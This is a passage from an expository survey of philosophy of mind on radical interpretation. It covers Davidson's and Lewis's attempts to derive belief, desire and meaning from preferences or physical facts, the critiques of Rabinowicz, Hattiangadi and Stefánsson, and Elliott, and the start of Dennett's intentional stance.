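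Their subjects chose between gambles for a few cents. One option might be to win 5 cents if a coin landed heads and lose 10 if tails, and the other to win 16 cents or lose 22. The experimenters gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1, then looked for other sums with equally spaced utilities. As with Ramsey's midpoints, if losing 4 cents is halfway in value between winning 6 cents and losing some larger sum, losing the larger sum has a utility of −3. This gave them six sums with utilities from −5 to 5. Those utilities implied many further preferences, which the experimenters could check. They concluded that this method can measure utility for some people in suitable circumstances.

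*Davidson: Decision and Interpretation*, by Harnay and Rème (2017), describes some of the difficulties the experimenters faced. They used a die marked with nonsense syllables, but people grew attached to particular syllables, for instance after one had come up three times in a row, so the experimenters delayed payment and switched between three dice. Runs of wins or losses also made people more optimistic or pessimistic.

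According to *Measuring the Economizing Mind*, the experimenters thought their findings supported expected utility theory. Davidson later judged that the theory, if one defines preference by behaviour, is "eminently testable, and palpably false". The psychologist Ward Edwards had investigated whether people choose differently when an experimenter describes the same gamble in different words, and Davidson came to ask how the experimenter could know what the words meant to the subject. The Stanford experimenters had assumed they knew, which was fairly safe because everyone there spoke English. But this meant that they had measured beliefs and desires by relying on an interpretation of language, which itself depends on knowing what people believe.

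### From gambles to sentences

Ramsey had to infer both belief and desire from preferences alone. In the 1970s, Davidson described an interpreter who has to infer both belief and meaning from only the sentences that a speaker holds true. In both cases, a mistake about one unknown can be offset by a matching mistake about the other. Ramsey solved this by finding a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half, and Davidson by assuming that the speaker is mostly right.

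Rabinowicz (2002), in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, explains why Davidson wanted an interpreter to know more than which sentences a speaker holds true. That might be enough to interpret Ana's remarks about the weather, but to interpret her abstract or theoretical sentences, the neighbour has to know what she counts as evidence for what. Suppose he thinks that one of her sentences means "there is a patter on the roof" and another means "it is raining". If he is right, becoming more confident of the patter should make her more confident of rain. He can only check this if he knows her degrees of belief.

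Ramsey's method yields degrees of belief, but the experimenter has to describe gambles to the agent. Jeffrey's theory doesn't need gambles, because the agent ranks propositions instead. But the neighbour can't start from such a ranking, because he would already have to know which propositions the agent was ranking.

Davidson therefore replaced Jeffrey's propositions with sentences that the interpreter doesn't yet understand. The neighbour's evidence is that Ana would rather one sentence were true than another. This is still a fact about her mind, but he can state it by quoting the two sentences. The "unified theory" that Davidson presented in 1980 is supposed to yield her degrees of belief, her desires and the meanings of her words from such facts alone.

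### Finding "not both"

Jeffrey's conditions on preferences are about propositions joined by "and", "or" and "not", so the neighbour first has to find these words in Ana's language. Davidson's idea was to look for a single connective, "not both", because logicians can define the others from it. If *p* | *q* means "not both *p* and *q*", then

- "not *p*" is *p* | *p*
- "*p* and *q*" is (*p* | *q*) | (*p* | *q*)
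- "*p* or *q*" is (*p* | *p*) | (*q* | *q*).

The sentence *q* | (*q* | *q*) means "not both *q* and not *q*", so it is true whatever happens. In Jeffrey's theory, such a sentence never ranks above both a sentence and its negation, or below both. In the earlier example, "Ana gets the job or she doesn't" ranked between her getting it and her not getting it.

Davidson's test uses this fact. The neighbour looks for a connective such that, whenever Ana ranks a sentence *p* above *q* | (*q* | *q*), she ranks *p* | *p* no higher than *q* | (*q* | *q*), and whenever she ranks *p* below it, she ranks *p* | *p* no lower. Some other connectives pass for trivial reasons. If the connective meant "if … then", *p* | *p* would mean "if *p* then *p*", which is always true. Davidson excludes "if … then" by requiring that *p* | *p* and *q* | *q* sometimes differ in rank. Rabinowicz adds that *q* | (*q* | *q*)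 must be ranked. This excludes "neither … nor", which would make that sentence a contradiction, because Jeffrey's theory doesn't rank contradictions.

This was Davidson's third attempt. In 1978 he had tried to identify "neither … nor" by assuming that anyone who prefers *p* to *q* also prefers "not *q*" to "not *p*". That assumption can fail. Suppose Ana already expects to keep her flat, so she would rather learn that she has won a holiday than that she can keep the flat. She would still much rather learn that she hasn't won the holiday than that she is losing the flat. Davidson hoped to avoid such cases by using only probabilistically independent sentences, but this restriction doesn't help, because the holiday and the flat could easily be independent.

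In 1979 Davidson tried "either … or, but not both", assuming that such a sentence always ranks somewhere between its two parts. The logician Stig Kanger showed him that it doesn't always. Suppose Ana thinks three results of her job application are equally likely: a rejection (worth 0 to her), a job at home (worth 2) and a job in Lisbon (worth 3). "A rejection or a job at home" is worth 1 on average, and "a rejection or a job in Lisbon" is worth 1.5. Both are true if she is rejected, and exactly one is true if she gets either job, so "either one or the other, but not both" is worth 2.5, more than either part.

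Even the final test can't distinguish "not both" from phrases such as "it is improbable that both". Rabinowicz suggests that the neighbour could try out the hypothesis that he has found "not both". If Ana's preferences then meet all Jeffrey's conditions, he has good reason to keep it, and if they don't, he can look for another candidate. This seems a fair answer, since scientists often have to test several assumptions together.

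### From degrees of belief to meanings

Once the neighbour has found the connectives, he can use the theorem Bolker proved for Jeffrey's theory to assign a degree of belief and a desirability to each of Ana's sentences, within the range the theorem allows. He might find, for instance, that she believes some sentence *s* to degree 0.9 and would be sorry if it were true, but he still wouldn't know what *s* means.

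He now applies the *principle of charity*, which Lepore and Ludwig, in *Davidson*, divide into two parts. First, the neighbour should take Ana to be responding to the same features of the world that he would respond to in her place. If her degree of belief in *s* rises whenever the sky darkens, he can try "it is going to rain" as the meaning of *s*. Second, he should find her reasonably coherent, so that her beliefs support one another and make sense of her actions. Flaten (2020), in *Toward a formal representation of radical interpretation*, describes a process of trial and error in which the interpreter first attributes his own beliefs to the speaker and then adjusts them to fit what he observes.

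The neighbour can't interpret each of Ana's sentences separately, because there is no limit to how many she could produce. Davidson wanted the interpretation to be the kind of theory that the logician Alfred Tarski had devised for formal languages. It would have a finite number of rules about words and how they combine, which the neighbour could use to work out the conditions under which any sentence is true. Once he has such a theory, he can treat Ana's degree of belief in *s* as her degree of belief *that it is going to rain*, and the desirability of *s* as a measure of how much she wants rain.

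Charity allows that Ana can be mistaken. If a garden sprinkler she can't see is wetting her window, the neighbour should expect her to believe, wrongly, that it is raining. But Davidson thought that interpreters who found someone wrong about nearly everything would have no reason to think they had identified that person's beliefs at all. He concluded that anyone who has beliefs must be right about most of the ordinary things around them. This conclusion depends on his further assumption that there is nothing more to someone's beliefs than an interpreter could find out.

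### Choosing between sentences

Davidson says that the neighbour could find out, without understanding the sentences, which ones Ana would rather have true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take him to mean that one can observe her choosing between sentences, which they find puzzling. If the neighbour shows Ana two written sentences and she points to one, she may be doing so because she wants it to be true or because she believes that it already is.

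He could try to make something depend on her choice, for example by bringing about whatever the sentence she picks describes. But he can't do that for a sentence he doesn't understand, and Ana would also have to believe that her choice had this effect. He can't explain it to her, and if he assumes she has worked it out, he is assuming she has a particular belief. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention the puzzle only in passing, but it looks like a serious gap in a method that is supposed to start without knowing her beliefs, her desires or what her words mean.

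### Too few sentences

Rabinowicz's main objection is that no language has enough sentences for Bolker's theorem. The theorem requires that, among the propositions the agent ranks, any that could be true can be divided into more specific ones without end. It also requires that for any collection of these propositions, even an infinite one, there is a proposition exactly as strong as all of them together.

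Ana's language can't meet both demands. If only finitely many of its sentences differed in logical strength, the neighbour would eventually reach some that he couldn't divide. If it has infinitely many simple sentences, he can always make a sentence more specific by adding "and" and a simple sentence that it doesn't already contain. But an infinite list could include, for every simple sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Any sentence as strong as the whole list would settle every question that the language can express, so he couldn't divide it. Rabinowicz proves that the two demands conflict for any language, since a language has at most as many sentences as there are whole numbers.

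Rabinowicz concludes that the project is "doomed from the start", but considers the reply that Davidson didn't expect exact results, and that a rich enough language might let the neighbour work out Ana's degrees of belief approximately. He answers that someone would have to prove this, that the proof wouldn't be trivial, and that Davidson never addressed the problem. "Doomed" seems too strong, since Ramsey's theorem makes a similarly unrealistic demand and his method is still useful. But Davidson did rely on a theorem that doesn't apply to the case he was interested in.

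### Does she like the rain?

Another problem would remain even if Ana had enough sentences. Her preferences fit many different sets of degrees of belief, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that this affects which sentences she counts as holding true. In their example, an agent believes one sentence to degree 0.6 and another to degree 0.4 according to one set, and a second set reverses the numbers. If holding a sentence true means believing it to a degree above 0.5, which of the two sentences the agent holds true depends on which set is used.

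To see what follows, suppose that *t* is the negation of *s*, and that these two descriptions fit Ana's preferences equally well:

| | First description: belief, desirability | Second description: belief, desirability |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.6, −0.67 | 0.4, −1 |
| *t* | 0.4, 1 | 0.6, 0.67 |

On both descriptions, Ana prefers *t* to *s*, and belief times desirability is the same in each row. Suppose it is raining, and the neighbour wants to interpret Ana as being right about the weather. On the first description she holds *s* true, so he takes *s* to mean "it is raining" and concludes that she would rather it were dry. On the second she holds *t* true, so he takes *t* to mean "it is raining" and concludes that she is pleased. Charity doesn't favour either description, because Ana is right about the rain on both.

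Davidson has a partial reply. All the descriptions that fit Ana's preferences agree about anything she is certain of, so the neighbour could start with the sentences she is certain are true. If he watches her in a downpour, he may well find out which sentence means that it is raining. But Davidson wanted degrees of belief so that he could interpret sentences about things people can't simply see, and Ana is certain of few of those. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that the problem arises for any threshold below 1 for holding a sentence true.

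### Fahrenheit and centigrade

Davidson accepted that several interpretations of a speaker may be equally good, and thought this no more troubling than being able to give a temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade. We use our own sentences to keep track of other people's states of mind, much as we use numbers to keep track of temperatures. Two interpreters can use different sentences for the same state without disagreeing about anything.

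Rawling argues that the comparison fails. There is a rule for converting Fahrenheit into centigrade, but none for converting one interpretation of Ana into another. More importantly, the two temperature scales apply to the same things and put them in the same order, whereas two interpretations of Ana need not even attribute the same number of beliefs to her. If she moves her hand to her head, one interpreter may see a signal, and explain it by what she believes and wants to communicate, while another sees her scratching an itch. According to Rawling, all acceptable interpretations must agree only on her dispositions to move in certain ways in certain circumstances. He concludes that if there is nothing more to beliefs than what interpreters can establish, and they can't establish any particular belief, then there are no beliefs. Davidson can't accept this, since the principle of charity presupposes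 that people have beliefs, most of them true.

Rawling is right that the two interpretations of Ana in the rain aren't like two temperature scales, because converting a temperature from one scale to the other doesn't change whether it is warm. But his conclusion that there are no beliefs follows only if the acceptable interpretations attribute no beliefs in common. The two interpretations differ on whether Ana likes the rain, but on both she believes it is raining. Davidson could say that whatever all acceptable interpretations have in common is true of her, and that there is no fact about the rest. How much would then be true of her depends on how far acceptable interpretations can differ, which neither Davidson nor his critics have worked out.

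### Why not reduce the mind to physics?

Davidson hoped to explain how belief, desire and meaning depend on one another and on the evidence. He didn't intend his procedure to define belief in physical terms, and it starts from Ana's preferences between sentences, which are already mental. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, he says that reducing the three to something behavioural, neurological or physiological is too much to ask, and that we can't analyse any one of them in terms of the others either.

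He nevertheless thought that every mental event *is* a physical event. As Lepore and Ludwig set it out, his argument has three premises. Every mental event causes, or results from, some physical event. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them under some description. And no strict laws connect mental descriptions with physical ones. Suppose Ana's decision to take her umbrella causes her arm to move. Some strict law must cover the two events, and since it can't mention decisions, it must be a law of physics. Her decision therefore has a physical description as well as a mental one. But it doesn't follow that everyone who makes the same decision is in the same physical state. Davidson called this view *anomalous monism*, because it holds that there is only one kind of thing but that no strict laws link the mental to the physical.

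He denied that there are such laws because of how interpretation works. Suppose a neuroscientist finds that one state of Ana's brain has always accompanied her belief that it is raining. One day she is in that state, but she hangs out her washing, leaves her umbrella behind and remarks on the sunshine. Her neighbour should conclude that she doesn't believe it is raining, whatever a brain scan shows, because no other interpretation makes sense of what she is doing. We attribute beliefs to people partly by asking what would make them reasonable, but physicists don't attribute mass or charge that way.

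Lepore and Ludwig call this argument cryptic, and point out that it assumes a strict law can't combine concepts that are governed by such different requirements. One could reply that the washing shows only that the neuroscientist picked the wrong brain state, and that some far more complicated physical condition might match the belief perfectly. Davidson still thought that Ana's beliefs depend on the physical facts. Flaten quotes his hope of explaining how mental content "supervenes on the observable and non-intentional", which means that two people could not differ in what they think without also differing in some observable, non-intentional respect. On this view, the physical facts about Ana settle what she believes, as far as anything does, even though no strict law connects the two.

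## Could someone who knew all the physical facts work out what a person believes?

Davidson's interpreter starts from Ana's preferences between sentences, which are already facts about her mind. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives his interpreter only physical facts. The interpreter knows how every particle in a person's body moves, what light and sound reach the person, their entire physical history, and what their body would have done in other circumstances. The interpreter must then work out what the person believes and wants, and what their words mean.

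Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to ask how the physical facts determine what Ana believes. He wasn't proposing a method for finding out, since nobody could know this much. He assumed that the physical facts do determine her beliefs, as far as anything does. If so, nobody could have exactly Ana's physical make-up and history but different beliefs.

### Defining beliefs by what they do

The interpreter needs principles that connect physical facts to beliefs, and Lewis takes these from common sense. Everyone knows, for example, that people who see rain usually come to believe that it is raining, and that people who believe this and want to stay dry usually take an umbrella. Lewis thinks that such knowledge forms a theory, and that "belief" and "desire" get their meaning from their roles in it.

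We can turn the theory into a definition by replacing its mental terms with letters. There are states X and Y such that rain in front of someone's eyes typically causes X, and X and Y together typically cause that person to take an umbrella. The belief that it is raining is whatever physical state plays the part of X, and the desire to stay dry is whatever state plays the part of Y. If no state plays its part perfectly, the one that comes closest will do, provided it comes close enough. The definition covers X and Y together, so the interpreter needn't know what Ana believes before finding out what she wants, or the other way round. (The full theory would have many more letters.)

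Lewis describes decision theory as a systematic statement of "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons". People who have never seen an equation can still use the theory to understand one another, just as they follow rules of grammar that they couldn't state.

Lewis's 1974 paper has two main principles for assigning beliefs and desires. The first is that the beliefs and desires we assign to Ana must give her good reasons for what her body does. If her arm goes up, raising it should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else she could have done. The second is a principle of charity, which requires that she believe and want roughly what we would if we had lived her life. In one version, Ana learns from evidence as we do and has the same basic values, so her beliefs and desires differ from ours only because her experiences do. Lewis allows for exceptions, since upbringing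 may also affect how people learn and what they value.

He adds four principles about language, but prefers to settle Ana's beliefs and desires first. While doing this, the interpreter treats her speech as more behaviour to explain, and works out what her words mean afterwards. Lewis thought Davidson relied too much on what people say as evidence of what they believe, and too little on what they do.

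Lewis later wrote that people know one another to be imperfectly rational, so common sense predicts only that Ana will make sense most of the time. If she buys a third jar of mustard because she has forgotten the other two, the interpreter needn't invent a clever reason. Many philosophers take Lewis to hold instead that the correct interpretation makes Ana as rational as possible. *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott 2023) lists this as a common misreading.

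### Why other people matter

The 1974 paper makes it look as if the interpreter should consider Ana on her own. Lewis (1983) changed this in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, using the example of a mass-produced pocket calculator. In calculators of this model, a certain hardware state counts as storing a particular number in memory because of what that state normally causes. In one faulty calculator, the state has different effects. Considered alone, this calculator gives us no reason to think that the state stores that number. But we would still say that it does, because it does in other calculators of the same model.

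Similarly, Lewis's interpreter looks for the scheme that works best for human beings in general, and then checks which states Ana is in. If she is in the state that normally makes people seek fame, she could count as wanting to be famous even if that state doesn't make her seek it. Lewis used the same idea to explain how a completely paralysed person can be in pain.

Lewis thought that beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, and that we use common sense to identify them. Elliott concludes that it is a mistake to read him as saying that Ana's beliefs are just whatever would best explain her own behaviour, a view Lewis rejected as a kind of behaviourism. Whether Lewis counts as an interpretationist depends on how one defines the word, and Elliott sees little point in arguing about it.

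On Lewis's view, what Ana wants depends partly on what happens inside other people. He acknowledged that this may seem odd, and described his view as a compromise. Ana's desire is a state of her own body, but that state is a desire for fame partly because of what it does in others. He also admitted that it may be unclear which group she belongs to, in which case what she wants may be partly indeterminate.

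### Evidence and behaviour together

Suppose Ana is afraid of clowns but never sees one. Her fear doesn't show in anything she does, but part of having that fear is that she would run away if she saw a clown. An interpreter therefore has to consider how she *would* behave if she had different experiences.

In 1983 Lewis made this a condition on interpretation, which he called a principle of fit. Suppose Ana's brain is in a state such that seeing dark clouds would put it into a second state, which would make her fetch her umbrella. If the interpreter assigns certain beliefs and utilities to the first state, he must assign to the second state the same utilities and the beliefs she would get by *conditionalising* on the evidence of dark clouds. To conditionalise is to rule out every possibility that conflicts with the evidence and scale up the probabilities of the rest in proportion, so that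 they again add up to 1. Fetching her umbrella must then have the highest expected utility, given the beliefs and utilities assigned to the second state. The same must hold for everything else she might experience.

Elliott uses this principle to correct another misreading of Lewis's theory, by the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi. The principle treats evidence and behaviour as two ends of a single network of causes, and how we interpret any state in the network affects how we should interpret the others. Hattiangadi instead compares the theory to an election. One voter prefers interpretations that make Ana's beliefs reasonable given her evidence, another prefers those that make sense of her behaviour, and a third prefers those with natural contents. The interpretation that best balances their preferences wins. But neither of the first two voters considers what Ana would have done if her evidence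 had been different, so her fear of clowns would not affect which interpretation wins.

This also helps with an objection several philosophers have raised. To judge whether Ana's beliefs are reasonable, the interpreter seems to need to know what she sees, but people's expectations affect what they see. To judge whether she did the best thing she could, he seems to need to know what she thought she could do. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson conclude that he needs mental facts before he can start. Elliott replies that the interpreter can solve for all of these at once, like simultaneous equations. If round objects typically cause a certain state in people, that is a reason to interpret it as an experience of something round, but only if the state also typically has the right effects on what they believe and do.

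Elliott applies this reply to a strange interpretation from the philosopher Robert Williams, on which Ana is always certain that the only thing she can do is what she in fact does. This interpretation fits her behaviour perfectly, because a sole option always has the highest expected utility, but it doesn't fit her evidence. No one who began with reasonable beliefs and learned from normal experiences would end up thinking that she never has a choice. The reply shows that Lewis's theory needn't be circular, although he never spelled out the whole network.

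### Does Ana wish her friend well?

Even an interpreter who takes all of this into account will find many incompatible interpretations that fit equally well. Lewis sketched an argument for this in 1983, and Elliott gives a numerical example.

A *possible world* is a complete way that things might be. We can sort possible worlds into groups, so that two worlds belong to the same group if Ana has exactly the same experiences and does exactly the same things throughout her life in both. These worlds can still differ in ways that never affect her. Suppose a friend emigrated years ago and Ana will never hear of her again. One group might contain three worlds, in which the friend has a hard life, an ordinary life and a happy life. Here are two interpretations of Ana, with Elliott's numbers:

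| | First interpretation: belief, utility | Second interpretation: belief, utility |
|---|---|---|
| Her friend has a hard life | 0.1, 3 | 0.3, 7 |
| Her friend has an ordinary life | 0.2, 6 | 0.3, 7 |
| Her friend has a happy life | 0.3, 9 | 0, 5 |

On the first interpretation, Ana wishes her friend well and thinks a happy life is the most likely of the three. On the second, she rules out a happy life and would like it least.

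Both interpretations give the group as a whole a degree of belief of 0.6. (The other 0.4 belongs to worlds in which Ana's experiences or actions are different.) To find the group's expected utility, we weight each utility by the degree of belief and divide by 0.6:

- first interpretation: (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7
- second interpretation: (0.3 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 + 0 × 5) / 0.6 = 4.2 / 0.6 = 7.

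Ana's options are different ways for her to behave. She behaves the same way in all three worlds, so an option that includes one of these worlds includes the other two. The expected utility of an option therefore depends only on how strongly she believes in each group of worlds and on the average utility within that group. Both are the same on the two interpretations, so the interpretations rank all her options in the same order.

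Ana has the same experiences in all three worlds, so any new evidence either rules out the whole group or leaves the proportions within it unchanged. The two interpretations therefore predict the same behaviour whatever evidence she receives. We can change the numbers in every other group in the same way, so the interpreter can't work out Ana's beliefs or preferences about anything that doesn't affect her experiences or actions.

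She may say that she hopes her friend is happy. But under the method Lewis preferred, the interpreter works out what her words mean from her beliefs and desires, so he can't yet use their meaning to decide between the two interpretations.

The interpreter might try to look at Ana's beliefs and values separately. Suppose one part of her brain holds her beliefs and another holds her values, and he knows what would happen if the same beliefs occurred with different values. If we combine the beliefs from the first interpretation with the utilities from the second, the group's expected utility is 6. The opposite combination gives 4.5. These differences might show up in what people with such combinations do. But Elliott points out that this doesn't help with a third interpretation, which has beliefs of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and utilities of 9, 6 and 3. It also gives an average of 7, but the hard life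 and the happy life have changed places, so Ana now thinks that her friend is probably miserable and is glad of it. Because the two lives have exchanged roles completely, examining her beliefs and values separately doesn't reveal any difference.

The argument assumes that Ana's basic values never change, which Lewis called a drastic simplification. If her values changed depending on her beliefs, two interpretations might eventually predict different behaviour. For example, someone who is confident that her partner loves her may gradually care more about his happiness, while someone who doubts it may not. Elliott doubts that people's values change systematically enough to remove the problem. Ana's example also uses Jeffrey's decision theory, but Elliott notes that similar results hold for the causal decision theory Lewis preferred and for theories like Savage's.

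### Reasonable beliefs only

Lewis addressed this problem by restricting which beliefs and desires an interpreter may assign. He called the permitted contents *eligible*. When several interpretations fit equally well, the correct one is the one that makes Ana's beliefs and desires reasonable for someone who has lived her life.

Elliott describes three kinds of restriction. Some basic desires are unintelligible, such as craving a saucer of mud for its own sake. Some ways of learning are also unintelligible, as when someone who has seen only green emeralds becomes confident that all the others are blue. And some contents are too contrived, such as that of a basic desire for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. According to *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, Lewis similarly thought that a theory of what words mean is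 better if it assigns them things and properties that are more natural. Much of the later discussion is about naturalness, but Elliott stresses that it was only one part of what Lewis meant by reasonable.

This counts against the second interpretation of Ana, since nothing in her life has given her reason to rule out her friend's happiness. But suppose another interpretation assigns the hard, ordinary and happy lives degrees of belief of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.3, and utilities of 4, 6 and 9. The expected utility is again 7, and this interpretation seems no less reasonable than the first. So the remedy can exclude bizarre interpretations, but it is hard to see how it could leave only one. Lewis thought it would narrow them down enough, but Elliott notes that Lewis gave little argument for this and said little about what the restrictions are.

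Another worry is that people disagree about what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, following Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, observe that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and values would interpret the same person in three different ways. Lewis had replied that interpreters can only go by their own opinion of what people ought to believe, since going by an opinion they don't hold would hardly be better. This is fair advice for an interpreter, but Lewis was asking what makes it a fact that Ana believes something, and that shouldn't depend on who is interpreting her.

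Williams describes a particularly troubling set of rivals, which he calls bubble interpretations. In these, Ana thinks it very unlikely that anything happens outside her immediate surroundings, and doesn't care whether it does. Elliott's arithmetic shows how such an interpretation could fit her behaviour. In each group, we move all of Ana's belief to a world with nothing beyond her surroundings, and give every world in the group the same utility, equal to the old average. In the example, one world gets a belief of 0.6 and every world in the group gets a utility of 7. Ana still goes to the station at the right time and posts letters to her aunt, but only because she expects certain experiences and values her own actions. Her beliefs obey the laws of probability, she updates them correctly and she maximises expected utility, so the formal rules of decision theory can't exclude this interpretation.

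Williams requires interpretations to make people as *responsive to reasons* as possible. Ana has seen trains arrive from other towns and has received letters from her aunt, so she has good reasons to believe that the towns and her aunt exist. She also has good reasons to care about her aunt. Someone in a bubble would be ignoring all these reasons. Williams therefore explains more definitely than Lewis did why a coherent interpretation can still be unreasonable. But according to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, Hattiangadi has argued that this requirement also fails to settle what people believe and desire. Nor does it seem to favour either of the two reasonable interpretations of Ana's feelings about her friend, because Ana has no evidence about what happened to her friend.

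### Other evidence is not another menu

Ramsey and Savage proved that suitable preferences fit only one set of degrees of belief, at least if utilities don't vary with the circumstances. Elliott argues that their theorems neither conflict with Lewis's argument nor help the interpreter, because they start from a complete ranking of options. To get that ranking from choices, we need to know what Ana would choose from many different *menus*, but the physical facts Lewis relies on are about what she would do given different *evidence*.

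Suppose Ana has four options, and the interpreter knows that she takes the best one. To find out how she ranks the third and the fourth, he could consider what she would do if she learned only that she was going to take one of those two. But she could not learn exactly this from any experience. Her evidence consists of sights, sounds and smells, and any evidence that an option is unavailable will also give her other information, which may change her ranking. For example, if she found that she could only dance or sing, what else she learned might change which of the two she preferred.

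Giving Ana more options wouldn't help. If she could make anything true, she would always choose the world she likes best, and if evidence ruled that world out, she would choose the best remaining one. By varying the evidence, the interpreter might discover how she ranks individual worlds, but not how she ranks less specific propositions, such as that it will rain tomorrow. That ranking depends on how likely she thinks the different worlds are, which she never has to consider if she can simply choose one.

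Elliott concludes that Lewis underestimated the problem. Lewis's argument concerned propositions that make no difference to Ana's experiences or behaviour, such as whether her distant friend is happy. But if we can't tell how she ranks her own options from what she would do given different evidence, there will also be many rival accounts of what she believes about her experiences and behaviour.

### Too weak, too strong or out of reach

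Hattiangadi and Stefánsson turn these difficulties into a general argument against explaining belief in physical terms with the help of decision theory. Such an explanation must leave no room for someone who is physically just like Ana but has different beliefs. It must also not rely on mental facts that it leaves unexplained. They argue that every existing representation theorem has at least one of three defects:

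- *It leaves beliefs open.* Jeffrey's theory makes fairly modest demands on preferences, but even perfect obedience to it is compatible with many different sets of degrees of belief.
- *It demands too much.* Savage gets a single set, but requires preferences between impossible acts. Even if we need only two acts whose results never vary, as Gaifman and Liu showed, each must have the same result whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years.
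- *It uses facts that the interpreter can't have.* Joyce adds a separate ranking of how confident Ana is in different propositions, and Bradley adds preferences between "if … then" propositions. The interpreter can't read either of these off her behaviour.

They think this is no accident. If having beliefs just *is* satisfying a theory, then everyone who has beliefs must satisfy it, including people who are muddled and inconsistent. The theory's conditions must therefore be weak, but weak conditions don't settle what a person believes. Conditions strong enough to settle it exclude actual people or bring in mental facts. They see little hope of finding a theorem that avoids both problems.

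Theories that describe how people actually choose have the same problem. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, for instance, allows for many common departures from expected utility. But an interpreter using it would infer "decision weights" instead of degrees of belief, and someone's choices don't show exactly which degrees of belief the weights correspond to. The theory also assumes that people simplify a decision before they make it, and the interpreter would have to ask them how.

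This is a strong argument against anyone who hopes to calculate beliefs from preferences alone, but Elliott replies that Lewis never hoped to do this. Elliott thinks it is also a misreading to say that Lewis depended on representation theorems, although they helped inspire him. The theorems also impose conditions that the decision theory itself does not. Ana can maximise expected utility perfectly while having preferences about only a dozen things, even if proving that her beliefs are unique would require her to have preferences about infinitely many. Lewis needs her to conform roughly to the theory, and he can use her evidence, the reasonableness of her beliefs and facts about other people to narrow down what she believes.

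Hattiangadi and Stefánsson anticipate the appeal to reasonableness and object that the interpreter would need to know how Ana understands her evidence and what she believed before she had any. Elliott's idea of solving for everything at once is a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it doesn't show that there is only one solution. His own example suggests that there are many, unless the restrictions on what is reasonable are very strict.

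### Would a rough answer do?

How serious this is depends on how much indeterminacy one can accept. Lewis accepted that if Ana's desires really conflict, like those of a compulsive thief, several interpretations may be equally good compromises. But he denied that two very different interpretations could both fit *all* the constraints perfectly. If anyone proved that two such interpretations fit the constraints found so far, he wrote, it would only show that some constraints were still missing. This makes sense for someone who is already sure that the physical facts settle what people believe, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts it.

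In 1983 Lewis added that when several schemes tie for best, Ana's beliefs are indeterminate wherever the schemes conflict. We could then say she has only the beliefs that all of them assign to her. He also considered the more daring idea that she has every belief that any of them assigns.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there are facts about what people believe, but they can still accept some indeterminacy. They grant that Ana may have no exact degree of belief that it will rain, in which case the correct interpretation should reflect this. They can't accept indeterminacy about things on which she has a definite view, and whether she wishes her friend well seems to be one of these. On both of the reasonable interpretations, she wishes her friend well and thinks a happy life the most likely of the three. The interpretations differ on whether an ordinary life is more likely than a hard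 one, and she may well have no settled opinion about that. If the restrictions on what is reasonable always left only differences of this kind, someone who believes that there are facts about beliefs could accept the result, but nobody has shown that the restrictions would do this.

Accepting approximate fit is a good reply to the complaint that decision theory demands too much of people. Lewis required only that people come close enough to the common-sense theory, just as a map can leave out a few streets and still be a map. But Elliott notes that looser conditions make the underdetermination worse, because more interpretations satisfy them. The interpretation on which Ana would dislike her friend's happiness fits her evidence and behaviour exactly as well as the first one does, so neither stricter nor looser standards of fit can exclude it.

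Adam Pautz has proposed also giving the interpreter the *phenomenal* facts, which are facts about what it is like to have an experience. Knowing how the rain looks and sounds to Ana would help him identify her evidence, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that it would show only what she is updating on, not what she believed beforehand. It also wouldn't settle whether she wishes her friend well, because her experiences of her surroundings are the same in all three worlds.

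It might settle this if hoping also has a distinctive feel, so that wishing someone well feels different from wishing them harm. Some philosophers think that thoughts and desires have a phenomenal character of their own. But then the interpreter would learn what Ana hopes from how her hoping feels to her, rather than from what she does. Ramsey's objection to measuring belief by feeling would apply here too. And if phenomenal facts are not physical, as some of these philosophers hold, an interpreter who knew only the physical facts would still not know what she hopes.

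## Is being well described as a believer enough to be one?

Lewis's interpreter looks for a state of Ana's body that plays the part of believing it is raining. Daniel Dennett thinks we can settle whether she believes it without finding any such state. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts two views of belief. On one, whether someone has a belief is an objective fact about what is going on inside them, like whether they have a virus. On the other, it depends on who is judging and what interests them, like whether someone has style or talent. Dennett takes something from both. He thinks it is an objective fact that Ana believes it is raining, but that the only way to discover it is to treat her as a rational agent and see how well this predicts what she does. On his view, if it reliably predicts a great deal of her behaviour, she has beliefs, and there is nothing more to having them.

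### Three ways to predict

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and facts about what the thing is made of. A cook does this in a modest way when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing will do what its makers meant it to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring just by looking at it, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. (If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, they will need physics again.)

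The *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent. Ana's neighbour first works out what she ought to believe, given her situation. As a rule, she ought to believe every truth that matters to her and that her experience has made available to her. She will know where her umbrella is, but not what proportion of the people on her bus wear glasses, though she could easily have counted. He then works out what she ought to want, starting with things like food, comfort and the absence of pain. Finally, he predicts that she will do what would satisfy those desires if her beliefs were true.

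False beliefs need a special explanation, and Dennett points out that the explanation relies on true beliefs. If Ana wrongly thinks a shop is shut because a friend told her so, she is still right that her friend said it. The neighbour starts by assuming that Ana is perfectly rational, then lowers his expectations as necessary, because people forget things and reason badly.

This is much less exact than Ramsey's method. The neighbour doesn't measure any preferences, and he usually gets no numbers. He may not be able to predict the words of a politician's speech, but he can often predict which side the politician will take.

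### Lecterns and thermostats

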